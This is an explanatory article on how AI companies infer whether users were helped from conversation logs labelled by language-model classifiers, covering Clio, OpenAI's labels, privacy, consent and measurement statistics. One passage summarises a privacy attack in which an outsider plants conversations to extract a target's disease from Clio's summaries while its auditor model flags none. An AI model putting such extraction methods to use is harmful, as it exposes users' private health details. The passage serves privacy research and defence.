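# Inferring user benefit from conversation logs with automated classifiers

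## What a chat log can show about whether someone was helped

Companies that run AI assistants keep conversation logs, which contain the text of each exchange between a person and an assistant, along with data such as its time and the model version. They use language models to label these logs by the million. Some labels identify the topic, while others concern how the user fared, such as whether their tone brightened, whether the task got done, and whether there were signs of distress or dependence. Researchers try to infer from this second kind of label whether a conversation helped the user.

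In an invented example, a user named Karin tells an assistant one evening that she has quarrelled with a colleague, Paul, who blamed her in front of their team for a mistake in a client report. She is furious and dreads facing him in the morning. The assistant asks what outcome she wants, and she says she wants to settle things with Paul without apologising for something she did not do. It drafts a message to him. She asks for a shorter version, gets one, writes "thanks, that's great", and leaves eleven minutes after she started.

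The log holds Karin's four messages, the assistant's replies and the time of each. A login or a browser cookie can link it to her other conversations, so an analyst can also see whether she came back, and on which days. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) used anonymised identifiers of this kind to follow 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through 812,650 conversations. The log would also show a thumbs-up if Karin had given one, but few people do. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found ratings on 0.6% of the turns in the logs of a coding assistant at Google. *UXBench* (2026) counted only 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with AI assistants, but more than 10,000 cases of a user repeating a request. Written praise is also scarce. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that 1.25% of user messages contain positive feedback, and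 attributes the low figure to people leaving once they have what they want.

Most of what matters to Karin happens outside the log. The log does not show how she felt when she closed the window, whether she sent the message, how Paul reacted, or his side of the quarrel. It also does not show the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the conversation or with a different model. She might have called a friend, slept on it, or written much the same message herself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, ran into these gaps when it sorted about 38,000 conversations in which people wanted advice about their own lives. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that transcripts could not show how people acted on the advice or whom they would have asked instead.

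Researchers can learn some of what a chat log leaves out by following up with the people who took part. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about a problem with health, work or relationships and the rest about hobbies. When asked two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. It is also hard to tell from a transcript how serious a problem is to the person who has it. The researchers had a language model grade each transcript for the seriousness of the problem, and its grades correlated only modestly (0.35) with the participants' own ratings.

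### Five meanings of "helped"

Someone who looks at Karin's log and concludes that the conversation went well may mean any of five things.

| Notion | Definition | What would settle it in Karin's case |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed sentiment | How positive or negative the user's wording is, whatever the user feels | Her words, which are all in the log |
| Felt mood | How the user feels, as they would report it | Asking her that evening |
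| User satisfaction | The user's own verdict on the exchange at the time, stated or inferred | Asking what she thought of the exchange; "that's great" is a hint |
| Task success | Whether the user achieved their goal in the conversation | Comparing the draft with her request for something short and conciliatory, without an apology |
| User benefit | How much better off the user is, by their own considered standards, than they would have been without the conversation | How things went with Paul, what she makes of it later, and how they would have gone otherwise |

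In many conversations all five rise together, but not always. Karin may write "thanks, that's great" out of habit while still as angry as before, so her wording is positive but her mood is no better. Or she may feel very relieved and leave without replying.

*GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small trial with university students, found a gap between the tone of students' messages and the mood they reported. The trial compared ways of practising mindfulness skills over 30 days, two of which involved a chatbot. Students picked one of five emojis for their mood before and after each session, and an automated scorer rated the tone of their first and last messages. Both measures ran from 0 to 10. Tone rose by an average of 4.28 points with the more structured chatbot and 1.59 with the general-purpose one, a statistically significant difference. Reported mood rose by 0.61 and 0.14,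 a difference that chance could easily explain, and the median student in each group reported no change. Poor scoring probably doesn't explain the gap, because the scorer agreed with human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other. But the trial could have missed a real difference in mood, because the two chatbot groups had only 27 students in total and five emojis can't capture small changes.

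Human readers also often miss the emotions that writers say they expressed. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked the emotions expressed in each of their own posts. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. On average across the emotions, the models identified half of the cases the writers had marked, while human readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race identified 29%. People write posts for an audience, so emotions in messages to an assistant may be easier or harder to read. Earlier work cited in *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* covered longer stretches of writing and found low to moderate correlations between the sentiment of a person's posts and their answers to emotion questionnaires.

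Mood and satisfaction can differ when the subject is painful. Karin may think the draft is excellent and still dread the morning, or she may feel calmer after typing out her grievance but find the draft useless. In the UK trial, people who discussed a personal problem reported lower well-being immediately afterwards than people who chatted about hobbies, though the gap had closed by the follow-up. The topic is a more likely reason for the gap than bad advice. A company that scored its assistant on users' mood would therefore give it lower scores for discussing painful subjects.

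A hasty reader may be satisfied with a response that fails the task. Karin skims the second draft, likes its tone, and misses that it contains the apology she wanted to avoid. Nam and colleagues warn of the same problem in programming, where a developer may be happy with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct one. Satisfaction can also differ without a measurable difference in results. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 198 people write two emails and revise them with feedback from one of four versions of the same model. Another 200 people discussed policy questions with the same four versions. Participants found the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement less satisfying than the other three, but the quality of the finished emails, as graded by another language model, did not differ significantly.

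The reverse case, a completed task and an unhappy user, occurs in simulations. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents carry out web tasks for users simulated by another language model. Among 646 runs in which the agent met every requirement of the original task, the simulated user gave five out of five in 62.7% and three or lower in 25.9%. In another run, the user wanted to confirm a fixed price before any job offer went out. The agent did not send the offer, so it failed the task but received five out of five. These results show that task completion and user ratings can differ, but because no real person took part, they are weak evidence of how often that happens.

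Task success and benefit can also differ. Suppose the draft is everything Karin asked for and she sends it, but Paul, who had forgotten the matter by dinner, takes it as a fresh attack. Or suppose she gives up without getting a draft she likes, but putting the quarrel into words has shown her that Paul had a point, and she goes to see him in the morning. She is better off even though the task failed. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which also relies on simulated users, describes a plainer case, in which a maths tutor gives the correct answer to a student who had asked to attempt the reasoning. The UK trial found that even advice people act on may not leave them better off than another conversation would. At follow-up, people who had talked through a problem were doing no better than those who had talked about hobbies. Both groups had talked to an AI, so the trial doesn't show how people would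 have fared with no conversation at all.

Chat logs don't record benefit itself, so researchers use proxies, measurable things that stand in for what they want to know. One common proxy is sentiment shift, the sentiment expressed in a user's last messages minus that in their first. Karin's log would score well on it, with fury at the start and "great" at the end. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reported a slight rise in expressed sentiment over conversations where people sought advice or company. It cautioned that the analysis covered expressed language in single conversations and could not establish lasting emotional benefit. A measure's criterion validity is how well it matches an independent measure of the thing it is meant to capture. Testing the criterion validity of sentiment shift as a measure of mood would mean comparing it with users'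 own reports, as the mindfulness trial did.

### Why companies use logs at all

Researchers can also ask users whether they were helped, but few answer. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated labels over more than 3 million conversations, while their pop-up survey drew 4,076 responses. Only around 400 respondents had enough conversations in English for the researchers to compare their answers with their ChatGPT use. People who answer are also unlikely to be typical. When Anthropic surveyed Claude users about productivity, the average answer was 5.1 on a seven-point scale, or "substantially more productive", but the company noted that active users willing to take a survey may report more benefit than the average user would.

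Trials can establish causes, but they are expensive. For the OpenAI and MIT project, researchers recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT daily for 28 days and paid $100 to each of the 981 who finished, close to $100,000 in payments alone. Many participants also had to talk about set topics, which is not how people normally use an assistant. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes platform data and controlled studies as complementary, because platform data capture what people do of their own accord, while controlled studies isolate the effect of particular features.

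Logs are easy to collect because the service already produces them, and they record ordinary use. Their size matters most for studying rare situations. Conversations like Karin's, in which someone turns to the assistant for personal or emotional reasons, made up 2.9% of Claude use in Anthropic's 2025 study, but the researchers started from about 4.5 million conversations and still had 131,484 to study.

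Studies of a company's logs do not cover all its users. The OpenAI and MIT researchers analysed only conversations in English. When Anthropic let three outside groups run studies on its logs in 2026, it excluded API users and business customers on its Team and Enterprise plans, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Researchers without such access can use public collections. The best known is WildChat, which contains conversations from people who got free use of GPT models in return for sharing their data. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat users resemble the heaviest users of Copilot far more than the typical ones. A handful of companies hold the better data, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges, so most findings about user benefit come from firms studying their own products.

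### Terms for describing labels

An LLM classifier is a language model that reads a conversation and answers a written question about it, and the answer becomes a label. Phang and colleagues, for example, asked whether the assistant's message contained a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie", and the model could answer yes, no or unsure. The "unsure" option matters because, as Anthropic warns, a model that must answer for every conversation will do so even without evidence. In Anthropic's invented example, the model labels a user as disliking running because they asked for book recommendations. A classifier asked how Karin felt at the end would also give an answer, even if the log contained no evidence for it.

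Agreement is the share of cases on which two raters, human or machine, give the same label. Some agreement happens by chance, especially when one label fits most cases. Kappa corrects for this, so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from four countries, a classifier that sorted conversations into work, coursework and personal use matched a human labeller in 88% of cases, with a kappa of 0.82. In Hicke and Tomlinson's study, two people judging whether users had completed their tasks agreed on 62% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.25. Two careful readers of Karin's log may therefore disagree about whether her task succeeded.

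Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the classifier flags. The four-country study also had a label for conversations in which the user was mainly expressing something, rather than asking a question or wanting a task done. The classifier caught most of these conversations (recall 0.78), but about two in three of the conversations it flagged were of another kind (precision 0.35).

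A base rate is how common a condition is among all conversations or users. Base rates vary widely between labels. In ChatGPT logs, for example, Phang and colleagues found personal questions far more often than pet names. When a condition is rare, even a classifier that seldom errs can produce more false positives than true positives.

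## Classifying conversations that no person reads

Companies mostly avoid having people read the conversations a classifier has labelled, which makes its mistakes harder to find. Users tell assistants private things about their health, work and relationships, and they send millions of messages a day, more than any staff could read. So companies use language models to read the conversations, and their analysts see only totals or short summaries.

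### How Clio sorts conversations

The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude and now calls Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works.

An analyst chooses a sample of conversations and writes questions about them. A simple program answers some questions, such as how many turns a conversation has. For others, a small language model reads the conversation and writes an answer. For example, it might answer a question about what Karin wanted with "the user wants help drafting a conciliatory message to a colleague". Its instructions are to leave out private information, so Paul's name should not appear.

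Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that acts like a position on a map, where sentences with similar meanings are close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into a number of groups chosen by the analyst. It assigns each answer to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Karin's answer would probably be grouped with other requests for help with awkward messages at work.

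A larger model reads a sample of answers from each group, or cluster, and writes a title and a short summary. A large dataset can yield thousands of clusters, so the model also arranges them under broader headings. The analyst can browse the titles, summaries and counts, but not the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

If a question has a fixed set of answers, such as "low", "medium" or "high" frustration, Clio skips clustering and counts the answers. Anthropic recommends this method for measuring how common something is, because clustering the same data twice produces different clusters.

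Clio has four privacy safeguards. It instructs the model that summarises conversations to omit private details, and gives the same instruction to the model that summarises clusters. It discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Finally, a model audits the cluster summaries and removes any that contain private information.

### How well Clio did in tests

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a second set, about harmful subjects. Claude both wrote and sorted these conversations, which may have made the task easier than sorting real ones. In a smaller check on real data, reviewers read 200 conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long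 conversations sometimes left out some of the user's requests.

These tests provide little evidence about measures of user benefit, because they covered what people talked about, not how they felt. Anthropic itself warns against citing the 2024 accuracy figures to support results about users' emotional states.

For the privacy test, the auditor model scored material from 5,000 conversations on a scale from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). A score of 3, which Anthropic counts as acceptable, means the details might match only a few thousand people. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. After the first summary, about 1.5% did, and no cluster summary scored below 4.

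Later work gives reason to doubt the auditor. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers. They mixed invented medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from WildChat and acted as an outsider who could add conversations to the data and read the resulting summaries. The outsider knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease. In the most vulnerable version, which used Qwen models, the outsider could name a disease for 65% of targets and was almost always right. With Claude models, which Anthropic uses, the figure was 17%. It was 2% in a test with 100,000 conversations, even though the outsider knew five symptoms. But in a separate test, the auditor flagged none of the 163 summaries that had revealed a disease.

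Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the researchers reported it, and described plans for better filtering and tighter access. It also commissioned a team at Imperial College London to test the privacy of the results it released from its 2026 pilot with outside research groups. The team spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. Anthropic considers an attack with planted conversations possible but too difficult to be worthwhile, because outsiders learn which weeks a study covered only after it ends, and their conversations would have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that people close to a study could know its design in advance, and that malicious actors reportedly already send Claude conversations in bulk. The Imperial test can't resolve this disagreement, because the team worked only from finished results and planted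 no conversations.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee in place of layered safeguards. A system adds random noise so that including or leaving out any one conversation hardly changes what it is likely to publish. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible outputs S,

P(output from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(output from D′ is in S) + δ.

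The smaller ε and δ are, the stronger the guarantee. Google's *Urania* (2025) applies this guarantee to the same job as Clio, adding noise when it groups conversations and selects keywords to describe them. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on it with ε set to 25, a weak setting that allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 72 billion. The diseases the outsider named were still right only 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio.

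The noise makes *Urania* miss topics that a system without it would find. Its guarantee covers individual conversations rather than people, so someone who confides in an assistant every evening gets less protection than someone who does so once.

### OpenAI's labels

In OpenAI's study with the MIT Media Lab, Phang and colleagues looked for emotional cues by having a model answer a fixed set of 25 questions. Five broad questions, on subjects such as loneliness and dependence, applied to every conversation. The other 20 were narrower, such as whether the user was seeking emotional support. The system ran a narrow question only if the answer to a related broad one was "yes", and otherwise recorded "no". This saved much computing, because most conversations have little emotional content, but a cue that the broad questions missed could not be detected later. In all, the system made about 36 million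 classifications.

For the study of ordinary ChatGPT use, the researchers kept the labels but not the text. They linked the labels to internal user identifiers, which let them follow about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. For each user and label, they calculated the daily share of conversations with that label and fitted a straight line to those shares. If Karin sought emotional support in one conversation in ten at first and in four in ten by the third month, her line would slope upwards, and OpenAI could learn this without anyone reading her conversations.

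Phang and colleagues report removing personal details from a separate, preliminary set of 398,707 conversations, but do not say they did this for the users they followed. In another OpenAI study, by Chatterji and colleagues in 2025, an internal tool removed personal details before five classifiers assigned labels from fixed lists, according to Annamalai and colleagues. OpenAI published only results that combined at least 100 users.

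Fixed labels leak less private information than written summaries, because a "yes" can't contain a name or a diagnosis. But they cover only what the researchers thought to ask about, whereas clusters can reveal uses that nobody expected.

### What privacy costs the measurement

Anthropic says that errors in its system are hard to catch because researchers can't open a conversation to check a label that looks wrong, and that a poorly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories. Its staff revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups in the 2026 pilot instead practised on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude data. One of the groups, at Oxford, was studying how people feel while using Claude. Anthropic withheld all the results of one of the group's questions because it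 strongly suspected that faulty wording had made the cluster descriptions misleading.

The descriptions can also make conversations sound worse than they are. Clio's instructions favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to name a problem even when it is minor. In Anthropic's example, a conversation in which the assistant agrees with a user ends up under the heading "uncritical sycophancy". An analyst who sees only the heading can't tell whether the agreement was justified.

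People do read some conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had 200 real conversations reviewed, and a few authorised staff can open conversations for purposes such as enforcing Anthropic's rules. Companies can also check classifiers against conversations that users submit through a feedback button. But few people press it, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. A classifier that identifies their moods accurately may be less accurate for someone like Karin, who says thanks and leaves.

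Privacy protections also make it hard to follow people over time. Companies can't label conversations they have deleted, so retention limits restrict how far back a study can go. The analyses in the 2024 Clio paper each covered between one and three weeks. Each study in the 2026 pilot drew its own random sample. Anthropic counts this as a protection because nobody can trace a person from one study to the next, and says it would have to reconsider the privacy risks if it supported long-term tracking.

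This is a serious gap for research on dependence. Suppose Karin returns to the quarrel with Paul on twenty evenings, and each time the assistant calms her down and she thanks it. Every conversation looks like a success, though the series might suggest that she is stuck, or that she has stopped talking to her friends. A study that samples one conversation in a hundred would most likely include none of the twenty, and if it included two, the analyst would mistake her for two satisfied users.

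OpenAI's identifiers solve this problem only in part. Phang and colleagues could see a label becoming more common in a user's conversations, but they lacked the information to tell whether ChatGPT or something else in the person's life was responsible. To protect privacy, they had linked the identifiers only to the labels and survey answers. ChatGPT also did not collect some facts they would have wanted, such as users' gender and earlier experience with AI.

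Minimum cluster sizes also hide rare cases. If only a handful of people in a sample describe a particular kind of harm, Clio drops the cluster or merges it into a broader one. After the Imperial College test, Anthropic decided to raise the minimum number of users substantially, which will protect people better but make uncommon harms harder to see.

### Consent and surveillance

A user might object to this even if no private detail leaks. Karin wrote to the assistant for help with a message, and did not ask for a model to assess whether she was lonely or too attached to the assistant. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some people may find Clio invasive and so trust AI assistants less. They also discuss the risk that someone could misuse such a system to intrude on privacy or civil liberties. The outside experts they consulted asked about governments' access to the data.

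Anthropic replies that analysts see only combined results, that it limits who can use Clio and how long it keeps data, and that Clio does not support analysis by location. It argues that the public benefits from knowing how people use AI, and that publishing its methods is better than doing the same work in secret. Anthropic's help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, says that the system extracts general patterns and omits private details, but publishing a description does not give users a choice.

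The promise that analysts see only combined results applies to research. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the auditor, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. The 2024 paper's examples involve abuse such as spam and reselling access to Claude rather than users' moods. But they show that the same system can single people out, so users' privacy depends on the company's rules as well as the system's design.

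Phang and colleagues at OpenAI argue that users should be told about any experiment on their emotional well-being and should have to opt in. They obtained explicit consent from everyone in their 28-day trial, but for the 6,000 people they followed on ChatGPT, they cite OpenAI's data policy and do not describe asking for consent. Observing people does not expose them to a new risk in the way that changing their assistant might, but someone who objects to being profiled may care little whether the company also changed the assistant. Similarly, for a study of programming in its pilot, Anthropic used only conversations from people who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models, but it mentions no such condition for the Oxford study of feelings.

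Privacy protections also make it harder for outsiders to check the companies' findings. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* reports that researchers complain that AI companies release only the data they want people to see. Anthropic's pilot partly addresses this complaint, because the outside groups chose their own questions and could publish unwelcome findings. But they still had to rely on Claude's labels and on Anthropic's review of what to release.

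Asking people to share their conversations would ease several of these problems. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, recommends that companies build tools for users to donate their data to researchers. Anthropic already runs interview studies that people choose to join, and may combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude. With permission, researchers could read the conversations behind surprising labels, follow the same people for months and ask them whether they were better off. But people willing to share their most emotional conversations may differ from those who are not.

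## How a classifier is checked, and what the check proves

Researchers can check a classifier by comparing its labels with people's readings of the same conversations, the answers to a public test, or evidence from outside the conversation, such as what users say about themselves. Only the last kind of evidence can show that a label measures user benefit.

### What each check compares

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes a typical check against human readers. Three people labelled 11 conversations and resolved their disagreements, then labelled 100 conversations independently. Anthropic compared their labels with Claude's and counted agreement above 80% as satisfactory.

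Comparing a classifier's labels with a careful reader's shows whether the classifier applies a written definition as the reader would. But both have only the log, so both would mark Karin's thanks as positive whatever her mood, and adding more readers would not help.

Reading the conversations can at least show that a label measures something unintended. Hicke and Tomlinson read 300 conversations that their classifier had sorted by whether the user's task was completed. They concluded that, apart from simple errors, the classifier mostly detected whether the user had a concrete task at all, which someone who only writes "Hi" does not.

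A public benchmark is a set of texts with accepted labels. Anthropic tested its sentiment classifier on benchmarks that included film reviews and tweets. A good score shows that the model can recognise sentiment in those texts, but it may not do as well on messages like Karin's. The benchmark may also define its labels differently. Anthropic found that most disagreements between its classifier and the benchmarks came from such a difference. The classifier rated the emotional tone of the language, while the benchmarks rated the writer's opinion of the subject. Neither rating measures whether the writer was better off afterwards.

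Testing a label's criterion validity requires evidence from outside the conversation that fits what the label is meant to measure. Users' own reports can test a label for mood, but a label for emotional reliance might require evidence of later behaviour, such as whether users see less of their friends. A label that predicts mood reports well may still be a poor measure of benefit, which also depends on what would have happened without the conversation.

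This evidence takes a lot of work to collect. Participants in *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional skill in language models, tagged their own mood shifts at every turn. They also compared possible replies and wrote an ideal one. Only 38 of the 200 conversations ran past six turns, which the paper attributes to the workload.

### Agreement and chance

Kappa corrects the observed agreement, p_o, for the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

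κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

To find p_e, we multiply the share of conversations that one rater gives a label by the share that the other rater gives the same label, then add the products for all the labels. For example, if a person and a classifier both look for distress in the same 1,000 conversations, p_e is the product of the shares they label as distress plus the product of the shares they label as not distress.

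| | Classifier: distress | Classifier: no distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: distress | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Person: no distress | 30 | 930 | 960 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The classifier and the person agree on 940 of the 1,000 conversations, or 94%. But each finds distress in 4% of conversations, so they would agree on about 92.3% by chance (0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.923). Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.22. The classifier misses 30 of the 40 conversations in which the person finds distress. A classifier that never reported distress would agree with the person more often, 96% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

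Some researchers consider kappa too harsh in such cases. For *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), three people judged whether translated tweets kept their sentiment, and all three agreed on 90.9% of them. Because one answer dominated, the paper reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, instead of kappa. Its value was 0.93. AC1 would be 0.94 for the classifier in the table above, so the choice of statistic can make the same classifier look excellent or poor. The classifier's precision and recall, both 25%, are more useful to someone who wants to find distressed users.

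Human labels are also uncertain. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated the model's replies agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so a classifier that disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong.

### Counting rare conditions

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose that 0.15% of conversations, rather than users, contain such signs, and that a classifier with 90% recall processes a million conversations. Its false-positive rate, the share of other conversations it wrongly flags, is 0.5%.

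| | Real cases | Other conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 1,350 | about 4,990 | about 6,340 |

Only 21% of flagged conversations are real cases, even though the classifier is right about more than 99% of all conversations. A company that used the flagged share as its estimate would report a rate of 0.63%, more than four times the true rate. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

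The Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening, works backwards from the flagged share to the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models. The flagged share consists of real cases caught and other conversations wrongly flagged:

flagged share = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

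true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

In the example, (0.634% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) recovers the true rate of 0.15%.

The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in the formula are accurate. Suppose the false-positive rate was 0.5% in testing but is 0.7% on live conversations. The classifier now flags about 8,340 conversations, and the formula, still using 0.5%, gives an estimate of 0.37%, about two and a half times the true rate. If the live false-positive rate were 0.3%, the formula would give a negative number.

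A small test cannot measure a low false-positive rate precisely. To measure a rate near 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to read about 19,000 conversations without the condition. Actual tests can be far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The researchers estimated the model's false-positive rate from 94 dissimilar pairs, three of which it misjudged, and used that estimate to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. They note that this correction assumes constant error rates. A false-positive rate of about 3% may be tolerable for a common condition, but for a condition found in 0.15% of conversations, false positives would far outnumber true positives.

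When a classifier flags nothing, its reported rate cannot be corrected for the cases it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions. It recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one batch it reported no failures. A rate of zero from such a checker puts no upper limit on the true rate, so people have to check the work themselves.

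### Errors that depend on the question and the writer

Small details of the question can change a classifier's error rates. *Safety-Flag* (2026) used a small model, Gemma 2 9B, to flag harmful content, then swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On one benchmark, the swap lowered the model's false-positive rate from 25% to 6% but raised the share of harmful items it missed from 12% to 30%.

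Current models are also sensitive to how a definition is worded. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had three models, including Claude Sonnet 5, label texts for concepts such as protest and hate speech. Rewording a definition without changing its rules changed between 1.4% and 22.2% of the labels on average, depending on the model and the concept. Replacing the definition with a rival published one changed 2.9% to 61.0%. The highest figure in each range comes from Claude's labels for fake news, where it tended to label all 50 texts in a batch the same way. When the researchers resubmitted one batch with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed. On the other five concepts, rewording changed at most 15.2% of labels.

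Labels should change when the definition does, and the researchers take such changes as evidence that the models applied the definitions they were given. But this also makes a figure for something like emotional reliance hard to interpret without the exact definition. Results also depend on how unclear cases are handled. Under one strict definition of protest, a model answered "indeterminate" for 63.2% of texts, often because the news report left out a required fact. Forcing those answers into "yes" or "no" could change the result by up to 63.2 percentage points.

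Asking a classifier the same question in several ways makes its labels more consistent. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) tested 20 equivalent prompts for sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for. The accuracy of GPT-4o mini, an older small model, ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the prompt. Taking the majority answer from ten prompts raised average accuracy by about 9% and greatly reduced the variation. But voting can't remove an error that all the prompts share.

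The length of an assistant's replies affects how a classifier grades them. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compared spoken dialogues, people favoured longer responses by 12.9%, and language models did so by 17.3%. Having the grading model reason before it answers helps with most biases. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that this raised accuracy from 83–91% to 91–94%, but those figures exclude length bias, which the paper treats as a harder case. If a new version of an assistant writes longer replies, its measured quality may rise for that reason alone.

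Classifiers are also inconsistent across languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had models judge the same material in different languages. GPT-4o had the highest agreement between languages on yes-or-no judgements, with a kappa of 0.54. According to *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), earlier studies found that models tend to give lower scores to text in languages with little training data. A company could therefore conclude that its assistant serves speakers of one language poorly when its classifier is just less accurate in that language.

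Dialect can distort emotional labels. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 messages in both Standard American English and African American English, with the same content. All 19 models he tested, including GPT-5, were more likely to label the African American English versions as angry. The gap averaged 15 percentage points but was statistically significant for only nine models. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, six openly available models labelled the sentiment of real tweets and of their Standard English translations. Even among tweets that kept their label when translated back into African American English, 13% to 48% got a different label in Standard English.

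A steady bias of this kind affects a user's first and last messages alike, so it partly cancels out in measures of sentiment shift, but not in a label such as "distressed", which a conversation receives only once. Törnberg warns that the usual comparison with a small set of human labels is unlikely to reveal such biases. Overall agreement can be high even when the classifier does badly for a minority of users.

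A model may also favour text from its own family, which matters because Anthropic uses Claude to label conversations with Claude. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four older families choose between pairs of answers. A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so the researchers compared the support that the same answers received from different judges. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other judges. Much of this difference seems to come from familiarity, since judges favoured text that was easier for them to predict.

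Other results are mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, but that a small Llama model marked its own down. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality and for differences between judges. The risk is probably greater when a classifier rates whether Claude's draft met Karin's request than when it rates her tone, because only the first task involves grading text from its own model family.

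### Combining human and machine labels

Researchers can have people read a random sample of the conversations they are studying, rather than rely on error rates from an old test. Prediction-powered inference uses this sample to correct the classifier's overall estimate. Suppose a classifier marks 70% of a million conversations as successful. People read a random 500 of them and judge 62% successful, while the classifier marked 69% of the same 500 as successful. The classifier's figure was 7 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the million is 63%.

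A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the machine labels count:

estimate = human average in sample + λ × (machine average overall − machine average in sample)

In this example, the estimate is 62% + λ × (70% − 69%). It is again 63% when λ = 1, and falls to the human average of 62% when λ = 0. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor classifier gets little weight. Design-based supervised learning applies a similar correction to statistical relationships, such as whether distress is more common in longer conversations.

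These methods need a sample in which every conversation had a known chance of being read. The conversations that users submit through a feedback button, which Anthropic used in its 2025 check, don't meet this requirement. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the condition being measured is more common in the test set than in live use, provided the classifier's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. They also show that standard prediction-powered inference can give wrong estimates in that situation, because the average error changes with the mix of cases.

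Comparing two assistants is harder still, because a classifier may judge one more accurately than the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models increased the error, putting that model 33 points behind. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, correctly showed that model ahead, but by 14.9 points.

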